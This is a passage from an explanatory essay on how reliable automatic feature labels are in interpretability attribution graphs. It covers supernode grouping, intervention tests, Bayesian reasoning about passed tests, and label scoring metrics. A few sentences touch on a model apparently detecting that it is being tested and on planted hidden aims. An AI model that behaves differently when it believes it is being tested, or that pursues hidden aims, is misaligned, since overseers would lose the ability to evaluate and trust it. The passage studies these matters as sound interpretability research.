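The pipeline does much better than the human annotators on feature detection, but this test compares descriptions only with other descriptions. If GPT-5 mini had wrongly labelled every member of a group "Texas", the condensed description would also be "Texas" and the judge could easily match them. The test also favours the pipeline, which used such descriptions to form its groups. The jump to 93.4% may partly reflect easier wrong options, because once the pipeline has sorted every feature, those left ungrouped are mostly ones it classed as irrelevant.

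Text detection is better evidence about the labels, because the snippets come from the features themselves. The pipeline and the human annotators perform equally well on this test. The score also barely changes as the average group grows from four features to 26. If errors in members' labels were independent and occurred at rates well below one half, a vote of 26 would remove nearly all of them, and the score should rise. Single features did slightly better on a similar test, at 85.4%, so pooling brought no visible gain. Pooling may still have helped. Larger groups need coarser descriptions, which could cancel the benefit, and some snippets may be hard to match with any description. The members' labels may also share the same errors.

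Two other judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave the pipeline a similar lead on feature detection and put the human groups about a point ahead on text detection. Comparing judges checks the grading but doesn't show whether the feature labels were right.

The most encouraging result comes from 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about other countries. For 97 of them, the pipeline produced a supernode for the intermediate step, such as Alabama in the prompt about Birmingham. In two of the other three graphs, the pipeline left suitable features ungrouped, and the third graph contained no suitable features.

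This result is limited evidence that redundancy protects stories from wrong labels. A prompt counted as a success if any supernode had a name that matched the expected state or country. Patel and colleagues knew which name to look for, so one right supernode among several was enough, without a majority. Someone reading a story about an unfamiliar computation doesn't have the answer in advance. GPT-5 mini could also have guessed "Alabama" from the prompt, although its instructions were to take names only from the feature descriptions. The result also covers only one step of each story. In a separate test on the 15 graphs, a judge matched a single feature's evidence to its description 80% of the time, and a majority of seven independent labels, each 80% reliable, would be right 97% of the time. Even if every step of a five-step story were right 97% of the time, independently, the whole story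 would be right 86% of the time.

Patel and colleagues also found that switching off the intermediate supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activations raised it. So the supernodes as a whole affect the answer, although the test doesn't check each member's label.

They then repeated the grouping on the same 100 prompts using the model's raw neurons instead of transcoder features, which is a third kind of cross-check. The pipeline placed only 22% of the neurons in supernodes, compared with 60% of the transcoder features. On the prompt about Burlington, the transcoder graph had a supernode for Vermont and the neuron graph didn't. According to Wimsatt, a mismatch like this means either that the two methods detect different things or that at least one is biased, and working out which can improve both. The neurons may carry information about Vermont in a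 form that is harder to name.

A model's later output can also help check labels. One prompt in a trial of 1,000 from Wikipedia was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma-2-2B continued with "Fork". The graph for this prompt contained supernodes for rivers, although the prompt mentions no water. When the model wrote more, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". The river labels had come from other texts, so this continuation is new evidence for them. But a language model had rated all 1,000 graphs for interesting or unexpected structure, and this was one of the ten that human reviewers then saw. A wrong label can make an ordinary computation look surprising, so this kind of search may also favour graphs with labelling mistakes.

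Patel and colleagues also tried about 200 addition problems. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers along two parallel paths, one that works out the last digit and one that estimates the size of the answer. Of the pipeline's 1,885 supernodes, only 12 had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most referred to particular symbols, such as "plus sign", or to saying a number. On a sample of 20 of these graphs, the supernodes still scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. A "plus sign" label may well be true of every feature in its group, and more features of the same kind would make that more certain, but the label would still not explain how the model added the numbers.

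## The view that interventions can verify each step

When several labellers make the same mistake, their agreement hides it, but an experiment on the model may expose it. An *intervention* changes a feature's activation while the model runs, so a researcher can see whether the effect claimed in the explanation follows. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe this as the field's method of verification for most of its short history. On this view, an explanation's length matters less than whether someone has tested its steps, because each step implies a prediction that can fail.

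### Ablation, amplification and swapping

To ablate a feature, the researcher sets its activation to zero and lets the rest of the model run. If the "Texas" features help to produce "Austin", removing them should make "Austin" less likely. Ameisen and colleagues usually go further and multiply each activation by −1, which reverses the feature's contribution. To amplify a feature, the researcher multiplies its activation by a number greater than one, which should have the opposite effect to ablation.

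A swap suppresses the features for one thing and adds features for another. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Haiku's Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is a more demanding test than ablation because the researcher must predict a particular new answer. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering "Austin", but few would make it answer "Sacramento".

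A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers, so the researcher has to decide where to intervene. Ameisen and colleagues choose a range of layers and hold the MLP outputs within it fixed, except for the intervention itself. They also keep the attention patterns fixed. Features inside the range can't respond to the intervention, so the experiment only shows effects on features in later layers.

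### Testing a link and testing the end

Suppose an explanation is that node A activates node B, which promotes the output. A researcher can test the link between A and B by changing A and measuring B. She can also change A and measure only the output, which is easier to measure and is usually what people care about, but A might affect the output without going through B.

Ameisen and colleagues tested links in their 18-layer model with a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays. Suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" supernode or the "sport" supernode greatly reduced the probability of "basketball". This drop would occur whether the two supernodes lay on parallel paths or one acted through the other. But suppressing one had comparatively little effect on the other's activation, so they lie on parallel paths.

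An arithmetic example from Ameisen and colleagues shows how much more a link test can reveal. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, the last digit and the size of the sum again have separate paths. When they suppressed the features for the 6, the last-digit path weakened and the size path stayed mostly intact, as the graph predicted. The model's answer changed from 95 to 98, as if it had added the 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The measurements along the two paths therefore support the explanation better than the wrong answers do.

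Ameisen and colleagues also compared the graph's influence scores for pairs of features with how much the later feature changed when they ablated the earlier one. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. This is good evidence for the edges but not for the labels, which the calculation doesn't use.

The graph's predictions are also most accurate close to the intervention. One layer later, the resulting changes in the replacement model and the real model have a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The discrepancies compound over further layers. A long path may therefore not work as described even if every short link in it passes its own test, which is one reason for researchers to test whole circuits as well.

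Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse". They usually change several features at once, check only the direction of the effect, and use the layer range where the effect is largest. All three choices make it easier for a wrong label to pass validation.

### What a passed test is worth

A true label can fail a test, perhaps because the researcher used the wrong strength, and a false label can pass. Suppose 80% of labels are true before any test, 90% of true labels pass and 30% of false labels pass. Of 1,000 labels, 720 true ones and 60 false ones would pass, so a label that passes has a 92% chance of being true. This is an application of Bayes' rule:

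P(true | pass) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the probability that the label is true before the test, s is the pass rate for true labels and f is the pass rate for false ones.

The calculation is simpler with odds. Each pass multiplies the odds that the label is true by s/f, which is 3 here, so odds of 4 to 1 rise to 12 to 1 after one pass and 36 to 1, or 97%, after two. The second test has to be independent of the first, meaning that a false label that passed the first test is no more likely than other false labels to pass the second. Two tests that suppress the same features at similar strengths wouldn't be independent.

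| Tests passed by every link | Chance that one link is right | Chance that all ten links are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 11% |
| One | 92% | 45% |
| Two independent tests | 97% | 76% |

Few explanations qualify for the lower rows on the first attempt, because all ten labels pass one test each only 8% of the time and two tests each only 2% of the time. Averaged over all possible test results, the probability that the explanation is right is still 11%, because testing a label doesn't change it. Testing helps by exposing labels that the researcher should repair or drop.

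About two of the ten labels would fail the first test. Each failed label still has a 36% chance of being true, so it is worth rechecking. If the researcher drops every link whose label failed, the chance that no false label remains is 0.94¹⁰, or 54%, but the explanation would then have gaps. She could instead replace failed labels and test the new ones until all ten pass. If the new labels are as reliable as the originals were before testing, this takes about 13 tests on average and gives a 45% chance that all ten labels are true. Raising that chance to 76% takes about 27 tests.

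A replacement label also needs to be tested on a new prediction. If the researcher chose it because it explains the result that the old label failed to predict, it will automatically pass the original test.

These figures depend heavily on how often false labels pass the test. If only 5% of false labels passed, one pass at every link would raise the chance that a ten-link story is correct to 87%. If 80% passed, the chance would rise to only 13%.

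### Which links to test first

With independent errors, raising one link's chance of being right from p to q multiplies the accuracy of the whole story by q/p. For a link that passes the test described above, the multiplier is

q/p = 3 / (1 + 2p)

Checking a link by intervention helps more when the link is weaker. If the check halves the link's chance of being wrong, a link with a 50% chance of being right rises to 75%, which multiplies the chance that the whole explanation is right by 1.5. A link with a 95% chance rises to about 98%, which multiplies it by only 1.03.

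If a ten-link story has two links with 50% accuracy and eight with 95%, the whole story has 17% accuracy before testing. That rises to 37% if the two weak links pass a test, but only to 22% if all eight strong links pass instead. Even a second pass on a weak link improves the story's accuracy more than a first pass on a strong one, because it raises the link's accuracy from 75% to 90% and so multiplies the story's accuracy by 1.2.

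The weak links are also more likely to fail, with a 40% chance compared with 13% for the strong ones. That's another reason to test them first, since a researcher who finds a bad link early can revise the explanation before testing the rest. Middle-layer labels are natural candidates for early testing. But if the conclusion depends on only three labels, the researcher should test those three first, however doubtful the others are.

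### The probe-prompting study

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested supernode labels with swaps. Their dataset contains 44,596 swap runs on Gemma-2-2B, using a public cross-layer transcoder with about 2.5 million features.

Their pipeline labels features by testing them on new sentences, rather than from the text snippets that activate them most. A language model writes about five short sentences on the concepts in the prompt, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and the pipeline records where each feature is most active. Fixed rules then give the feature a role and a name. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" is named "Texas". On the Dallas prompt, another feature looked like a detector for the word "is". In the new sentences it peaked on "is", "the" and "as" before the word "capital", so the rules named it "Say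 (capital)". Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

The prompts ask for a state's capital given one of its cities, a book's author given a character, a company's founder given a product, or a painter's first name given a painting. To swap Indiana for Minnesota, for example, Birardi and Paulo multiply the Indiana features by −2 and add the Minnesota features at 20 times their original strength. They then check whether "Saint Paul" appears in the model's next few words. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, they let the attention patterns change.

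They compared the labelled features with two controls. The random control uses the same number of features from the same layers, but none from a relevant supernode. The influence-matched control adds the most influential features in each graph, regardless of label, until their total influence equals that of the labelled set.

| Domain | Pairs | Labelled features | Random features | Influence-matched features |
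|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

For capitals, authors and founders, the labelled features clearly do better than both controls. For painters, the influence-matched control covered only 56 of the 90 pairs, and on those pairs the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.23). The paper's figures for the random control on capitals conflict. It gives 4.6% for single random sets at the default strength but 0.7% for the best of three sets, and picking the best can't lower the rate. Both figures are far below 72.8%.

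### How the search raised the success rates

The success rates for labelled features come from two searches. Each domain has three fields: the thing named in the prompt, the intermediate step and the answer. For capitals, these are the city, the state and the capital. A swap can use one, two or all three fields, which makes seven combinations. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo report the combination that worked best.

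They also search for a better strength when a swap fails at the default of 20. They first try seven strengths from 0.1 to 20 and stop at the first success. If none works, they find the interval in which the model's output probabilities begin to change most sharply and try six more strengths inside it. Most of the strengths that made a failed swap succeed were near 2.4 or 6.9, so the default was often too strong. Strengths of 50, 100 and 200 produced no new successes on 80 near misses.

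| Domain | All three fields at strength 20 | Best single combination for the domain | Best combination for each pair | After the strength search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 31.4% | 43.6% | 69.8% | 72.8% |
| Authors | 6.7% | 66.7% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Founders | 23.5% | 34.1% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Painters | 4.4% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from the choice of fields. Adding the input field usually made the swap worse. For authors, swapping the book and author fields together succeeded on 66.7% of pairs, but adding the character reduced this to about 6%. A researcher could choose the best combination for a whole domain in advance, but to choose the best one for each pair, she would first have to see which produced the expected answer.

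A test that tries many strengths and counts any success can pass a false label by chance. If a false label had a 5% chance of passing at each strength, and the attempts were independent, 13 attempts would give it a 49% chance of passing at least once, so the control needs the same number of attempts. Birardi and Paulo gave the random control the same strength search, but they took the best of three random sets for each pair, while the labelled features had seven combinations. If the random sets succeeded independently, at least one of seven would have succeeded on about 2% of capital pairs and 17% of founder pairs, so the extra attempts explain little of the difference between the labelled features and the control.

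Neuronpedia has a version of the Dallas graph that a person grouped by hand, which allowed a comparison with human labels. Birardi and Paulo started from each of the other 49 states and tried to change the answer to "Austin". The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human groups for 38, while random features never did. The two-state difference is too small to show which groups are better. In both cases, the features to suppress came from the automatic groups, so the human labels only determined which features to amplify.

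The most influential features succeeded for six states at best. But in an earlier version of the experiment, Birardi and Paulo kept these features' automatic labels and tried different combinations of fields. The 200 most influential features then succeeded for 82% of the states, compared with 2% when used as one unlabelled set. The difference could come from the labels or from having seven attempts.

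As another control, Birardi and Paulo shuffled the human labels among the same 22 features and again tried seven combinations and the strength search. They had no successes in 49 states, which suggests that the labels mattered. The comparison is imperfect because the features selected by the shuffled labels had less than a third of the influence of those selected by the correct ones.

### Losing an answer and gaining one

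The study also shows why the choice of prediction matters in the Bayesian model. At the default settings, the labelled features removed the original capital from the output 93% of the time, and random features 83% of the time. In the other three domains, random features removed the original answer more often than labelled ones. A researcher who only checked whether the answer disappeared would therefore learn almost nothing about the labels.

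Getting the model to produce a particular new answer is much harder to do by accident. For capitals at the default settings, the labelled features succeeded 31% of the time and random ones at most 4.6%. If we use these rates as estimates of how often true and false labels pass, a successful swap would be strong evidence that a label is true, multiplying the odds by about 7. A failed swap would be weak evidence against the label, multiplying the odds by about 0.7, so a label with an 80% chance of being true would still have a 74% chance.

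That is only a rough guide, because some of the labels in the study were presumably false, and a random feature isn't the same as a relevant feature with a wrong label. The rates also apply to whole sets of features, and Birardi and Paulo didn't estimate how often an individual true or false label passes.

### What a successful swap leaves untested

This study measures success by the model's final answer. If the researcher amplifies features for both Texas and saying "Austin", the second group can produce the answer even if the first has the wrong label. For capitals, amplifying the answer field alone succeeded on 19.8% of pairs, and these successes bypassed the link from the state to the capital.

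Swapping only the intermediate field comes closer to testing that link. At the default strength, the swap succeeded on 24.1% of pairs for capitals, 63.3% for authors, 9.1% for founders and 1.1% for painters. But Birardi and Paulo still measured the output, not the activation of the answer features. To test the link directly, a researcher would swap only the Texas features and check whether the features for saying "Austin" changed as the explanation predicts.

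Swapping the city alone should in principle test the whole chain from Dallas to Austin, but it succeeded on only 8.3% of capital pairs. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the original city is still in the prompt and attention can continue to bring information from it.

A swap may also involve too many features to confirm each one's label. In the Dallas comparison, the automatic groups amplified about 97 features at a time and the human groups about four, with almost the same success. A few well-chosen features can therefore be enough, so some of the 97 could have wrong labels without affecting the result. (Other swaps need a larger group. To change the founder to Mark Zuckerberg, all 67 Facebook features worked for some starting companies, but the ten most influential never did.)

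A high success rate doesn't always come with consistent labels either. Some features appear in the graphs for two different books, and Birardi and Paulo classed 40% of these features' group assignments as inconsistent, compared with 7% for state capitals. Yet the book-author task had the highest success rate. Birardi and Paulo suspect that their software matched literary names badly, so the true inconsistency may be lower.

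The rule for counting successes is also generous, since a single distinctive word from the target anywhere in the continuation is enough. Birardi and Paulo adopted it after reading outputs that a stricter rule had marked as failures and finding that most were correct. They applied it to the controls too. But the rule also counted a swap to Monet's *Water Lilies* as a success when "Claude" reached a probability of only about 6% and "Georges", the first name of the original painter, Seurat, remained dominant.

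A failed intervention can reveal more about a label than a successful one. When Birardi and Paulo tried to change the model's answer from the founder of the company that makes Windows to the founder of Oculus, the features labelled "company" made it say "Rift", an Oculus product. The label was probably wrong, or at least too broad. Similarly, features labelled "Kansas" led the model to answer Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka, the capital. Birardi and Paulo treat such explanations as hypotheses and don't claim that their method fully identifies the mechanism.

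### Confirming the cause without confirming the description

Even a good link test can confirm that a node has an effect without testing all of its label. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as a gap between causal evidence and causal claims. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of claim: that A and B occur together (association), that changing A changes B (intervention), and that changing A would have changed B in one particular case (counterfactual). Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't establish the next.

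Labels based on snippets describe when a feature is active, so they rest on associations, while ablations provide evidence about the effects of interventions. If changing a feature makes a model refuse more requests, a researcher can conclude that the feature affects refusal on the prompts she tested. Joshi and colleagues point out that she can't yet call it "the refusal mechanism" or assume that it will have the same effect on new attempts to get round the model's safeguards.

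This is less of a problem for an explanation of one prompt, because a researcher can run the model again on exactly the same prompt with one feature changed and so observe many counterfactuals directly. It is harder to determine what the feature represents. According to Joshi and colleagues, neither automatic labels nor interventions can do this precisely. Several descriptions may fit every result so far, and researchers can distinguish them only with an experiment for which they imply different results.

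Šekrst and Geld make a similar point about natural language autoencoders, in which one network describes an activation in English and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. They imagine a description which says that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and "is the model deciding to soften bad news". The first claim identifies the state, while the second characterises what it does. The second network might rebuild the activation just as well if the claim about bad news were missing or false.

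They regard interventions as a better test, because only a true account of what a state does should correctly predict the effects of changing it. But they describe a case in which interventions weren't enough. Anthropic researchers used an autoencoder to find a state that seemed to represent a model's belief that it was being tested. Its readings changed as expected when the researchers steered the model or made the prompts more realistic. This confirmed that some state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not that the state is a belief, because a state that responds to artificial wording or a benchmark's format would have behaved the same way.

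These untested parts limit what further testing can achieve in a long explanation. Suppose each label contains one claim that interventions test and one that they don't, and each untested claim has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. Even if experiments made every tested claim certain, a ten-step explanation would have at most a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being entirely right.

The best reply is to divide the label into separate claims and find a prediction for each. If the Texas features supply the state, swapping them for California's should change the model's answer to a question about the state's largest city as well as its capital. If they only help the model say "Austin", the answer about the largest city should not change. To distinguish "Texas" from "American South", the researcher can check whether the features are active on prompts about Georgia. When a difference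 doesn't matter to the explanation, she can choose the broader label and claim less.

For autoencoders, Šekrst and Geld propose reporting what identifies a state separately from what it supposedly does, and marking the second part as a hypothesis until an intervention supports it. They also suggest editing a claim in the description and checking whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it does, researchers can test the claim by using the difference to steer the model. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score provides no support for that claim.

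The same approach could help with the state that seems to represent a belief about being tested. Researchers could put ordinary requests in a benchmark format and write realistic tests without that format. If the state appears with the format whether or not the request is a test, the label is wrong. But this rules out only the alternative explanations that researchers have thought to test, and Šekrst and Geld note that a model's belief about being tested can't be observed directly. For hidden aims, researchers know the correct answer only in models where they planted the aim themselves.

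## How often is a single label wrong?

All three views depend on the label error rate, which the calculations so far have assumed. An explanation that uses ten labels is entirely right 60% of the time if 5% of labels are wrong, but only 11% of the time if 20% are. Researchers seldom measure this rate. They usually publish label scores, which a language model can compute for thousands of features at low cost.

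### What the scores measure

OpenAI researchers introduced the simulation score in 2023. A language model reads the label and a text, then predicts how active the feature is on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real values, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The score can also be negative.

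Detection is cheaper. A judge, usually another language model, reads the label and decides which of several new texts activate the feature. For M texts, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the score as

(1/M) Σ 1[ŷ = y]

where y is 1 if the feature is active on a text and 0 if it isn't, ŷ is the judge's answer, and each match counts as 1. The score is therefore the share of correct answers. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini labelled 100 neurons and judged each label on 20 texts, half of which activated the neuron. The average was 0.866 for a model that allows only a few neurons to be active at once, and between 0.565 and 0.667 for ordinary models. Guessing gives 0.5.

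In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model sorts 50 documents into bins by how strongly they should activate a feature. The score is the rank correlation between its bins and the true bins, so a 0.7 on this test doesn't mean the same as a 0.7 on a detection test.

Precision and recall show whether a label is too broad or too narrow. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the feature. Recall is the share of inputs activating the feature that fit the label. Their harmonic mean, F1, is low if either of them is low. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

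| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Checking a label only against the inputs that activate a feature most strongly measures only recall, so it can't show, for example, whether the label should be "pet" or "animal".

### Why scores can't be multiplied along a story

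An F1 score measures how well one label fits many inputs, while the label error rate is the fraction of labels in a collection that are false. An F1 of 0.80 for "dog" therefore doesn't mean the label has an 80% chance of being true, since we already know it is too narrow.

Very different label error rates can produce the same average score. A detection average of 0.866 would result if 27% of the labels were wrong and did no better than guessing, while the rest were perfect. It would also result if every label were true but the judge misapplied them to 13% of the texts.

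Multiplying the label scores in a multi-step explanation therefore doesn't give the probability that the explanation is right. Five randomly chosen labels would each have a detection score of about 0.5, so the product would imply a 3% chance that the explanation is right, when the real chance is close to zero. If all five labels were true but a careless judge applied each one correctly only 90% of the time, the product would be 59%.

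The score of a single label is also imprecise. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how far a measured score can be from the one that unlimited data would give. For accuracy on n random inputs, the difference is at most

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 20 inputs and 95% confidence, that is 30 percentage points. The bound is cautious, and the usual approximation gives about 15 points for a score of 0.87, but even that could make a mediocre label look good. Reducing the bound to five points takes 738 inputs. If the researcher uses the same inputs to choose among 1,000 candidate labels, it takes about 2,100, because one of many candidates is likely to do well by luck.

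### High scores for poor labels

Larger samples don't help if they rarely include the inputs that would expose a mistake. Suppose the "Texas" features are active on one text in 1,000, and one text in 100 is about some other Southern state. The label "American South" fits every active text, and it would lead the judge to wrongly predict activity on only about 1% of the inactive texts. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts, the label would score 99.5%, although its precision is only 9%. This mistake would make the conclusion in the Dallas example false.

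Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores for this kind of weakness. They randomly removed half the examples of each neuron's correct concept to imitate a label that is too narrow. Separately, they added enough random wrong examples to double the total, to imitate a label that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases, but only five did so consistently, including F1 and ordinary correlation. Balanced accuracy, which is roughly what a detection test measures when half its examples are active, fell for only 54% of real neurons when the label became too broad.

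Correlation also failed this test when half of the inputs came from the feature's strongest activations, as in OpenAI's original method. On neurons with known functions, the researchers measured how well each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation achieved 0.88 on ordinary samples and 0.66 on the mixture of top and random inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had reported that scores are significantly lower on random text than on this mixture.

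OpenAI used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each label, they tested sentences containing words that fit it and searched a large body of text for other words that activated the neuron. The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall was 0.50. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday".

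The original test had used ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The test can expose the mistake only if "2001" appears in one of the five random texts. If it appears in a share q of all texts, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

or about 0.5% when one text in 1,000 contains it. The label would therefore almost always get a perfect score with a precision of one half.

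Among the 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so a higher simulation score didn't indicate a better label. However, all the scores were above 0.8, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. A precision of 0.64 could mean that every label was somewhat too broad, rather than that 36% of the labels were wrong. The researchers counted any positive activation as a response, so recall includes weak responses that the labels may not have been meant to cover. Single neurons also tend to mix meanings more than transcoder features do, so these figures may not apply to current attribution graphs.

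High scores don't show that a model has learned anything either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models, a family of open language models, with random numbers. They then trained sparse autoencoders, which are dictionaries that rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. They used Llama 3.1 70B to label the features and to judge the labels by "fuzzing", a test in which Llama is given texts with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the label.

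In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the random versions' scores overlapped with the trained version's. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

The labels for the random models may well be correct. Their features mostly respond to one or a few tokens, and a feature can detect the word "Dallas" even if the model does nothing useful with it. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. An average score can therefore be high because many features are easy to label, which makes it a poor guide to how accurate the labels are for the abstract features in the middle of an explanation.

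### Scores for the Dallas story

Arora and colleagues scored labels for the Dallas prompt itself, using eight supernodes that researchers had grouped by hand in an earlier study of Llama 3.1 8B. Each supernode had two descriptions. One covered the words in the prompt that activate it, and the other covered the next words that it promotes or suppresses. An expert and a language model wrote descriptions from the same evidence, and a second model, the simulator, scored them. The table gives the correlations:

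| Supernode | Expert, input | Expert, output | Model, input | Model, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.784 | 0.610 | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.951 | 0.871 | 0.997 |
| capital | 0.907 | 0.792 | 0.928 | 0.828 |
| location | 0.618 | 0.579 | 0.771 | 0.739 |
| say Austin | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.437 | 0.598 |
| say a capital | 0.853 | 0.518 | 0.797 | 0.727 |
| say a location | 0.545 | 0.656 | 0.465 | 0.846 |
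| state | 0.933 | 0.477 | 0.981 | 0.810 |
| Mean | 0.779 | 0.648 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

On average, the model matched the expert on inputs and did much better on outputs, but scores varied widely. The "Texas" descriptions are excellent for both inputs and outputs. For "state", the expert's input description scored 0.933 and the output description 0.477, so one label can be a good description of what activates a supernode and a poor description of what it does. The low input score for "say Austin" shows that the model's description of what activates the supernode predicts little. The name could still be right, because it is a claim about the output.

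The comparison also favours the model, because its score is the best of 20 candidate descriptions. If 20 equally good descriptions had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best would score about 0.09 above the average. Some of the real gain presumably comes from better descriptions, but we can't tell how much from the table. The simulator also makes predictions on the same prompts the explainer used, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues recommend separate data for writing and testing a label.

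Arora and colleagues then ran the whole pipeline with automatic groups and switched off one group at a time. The results for the most important groups agreed with their labels. The model normally answered "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Without the group labelled "capital city first token", its top answer became "Texas". Without "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Switching off a group that supposedly suppresses southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%.

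These results support a few labels. The test hardly checked the labels of 22 of the 25 groups in the published results for this prompt, because those groups changed the probability of "Austin" by less than three percentage points. The paper's appendix also gives two different short labels for some groups. One group is labelled "not[factual city answers]" in one table and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in another, where "not" means that the group suppresses those answers. Both labels summarise longer descriptions, but each would give a reader a different idea of what the group does.

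### What apparent failures reveal

A more direct way to find wrong labels is to examine the features where two labels disagree. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to describe its own features, using Neuronpedia labels as the correct answers. They tested it on 1,550 new features. GPT-4.1-mini rated how similar each of the model's labels was to the Neuronpedia label, from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76.

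They then examined 100 of the cases that scored zero. About 27% were real mistakes by the trained model. In 43.5%, the original Neuronpedia label was poor. Another 18% involved features that are active too rarely to describe well, and in 11% the judge's score was wrong. One of the poorly labeled features responds to phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia described it as technical terms about computational or algorithmic processes, while the trained model correctly described it as phrases that compare or contrast ideas.

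These percentages are shares of apparent failures, not rates of wrong labels. Since the average score was 0.76, at most 24% of all features can have scored zero. If the 100 cases are typical, 43.5% of those zeros come from poor Neuronpedia labels, so poor labels exposed in this way make up at most about 10% of all features. The true share could be far smaller, because many features may have received middling scores instead of zeros.

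The label error rate could also be higher than this figure. The trained model learned from Neuronpedia labels, so it may repeat their mistakes, and two matching wrong labels get a high score. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes the same problem in a dataset of 400,000 labelled documents. Automatic tools look for labels that disagree with a model trained on the dataset, but when the mistakes are frequent and systematic, the model learns them and becomes confident in the wrong labels. People therefore have to review the documents to find the error rate.

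Li and colleagues also computed simulation scores, which don't depend on agreement with Neuronpedia. The original labels averaged 0.43 and the trained model's labels averaged 0.45. An error rate can't be calculated from these scores, and the study's results are consistent with a rate of either 5% or 20%.

### Wrong, vague and partly right

Labels fail in different ways, which is part of the difficulty. The Neuronpedia label about algorithms is wrong. A vague label is harder to classify because it may not be specific enough to be false. More than 30% of the GPT-4 neuron labels contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which trains a model to write labels, tells the judge that filters its data to be cautious about descriptions such as "things" and "important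 words".

Even a true label may not identify its feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 features labelled by people and finds that one description can fit many features. The paper predicts that the problem is worse for machine-written labels but doesn't measure it. Two features labelled "Texas" could have different roles in an explanation, and their labels wouldn't distinguish them.

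A partly right label describes only some of what a feature does. If a feature responds to both Texas and rodeos, the label "Texas" has perfect precision but leaves out rodeos. This omission does no harm on the Dallas prompt but could mislead readers on a prompt about rodeos in Canada.

Some labels are true in general but unhelpful on a particular prompt, like "capital (economics)" in the Dallas graph. In a similar case from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), a feature that promotes "happy" and "happily" also slightly raises the score for "guilty" in a text about a jury. The feature's label is correct but does little to explain a legal verdict.

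Other labels are right only on the prompt being studied. The group that Arora and colleagues labelled as suppressing southern capitals behaved as expected on the Dallas prompt. On a prompt whose answer was Atlanta, removing the group should have made "Atlanta" more likely, but the probability with it removed was 26.6%, compared with about 34% when the researchers removed several unrelated groups. The label may therefore be good enough to explain the Dallas prompt but false as a general description.

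The label error rate thus depends on what the labels are for. A researcher explaining one prompt can accept a label that is true only on that prompt, and should reject one that is true on every other prompt but false on that one. Someone who wants to reuse labels across many prompts should reject the first label and can accept the second, and so would count different errors in the same graph.

### Turning a score into a probability

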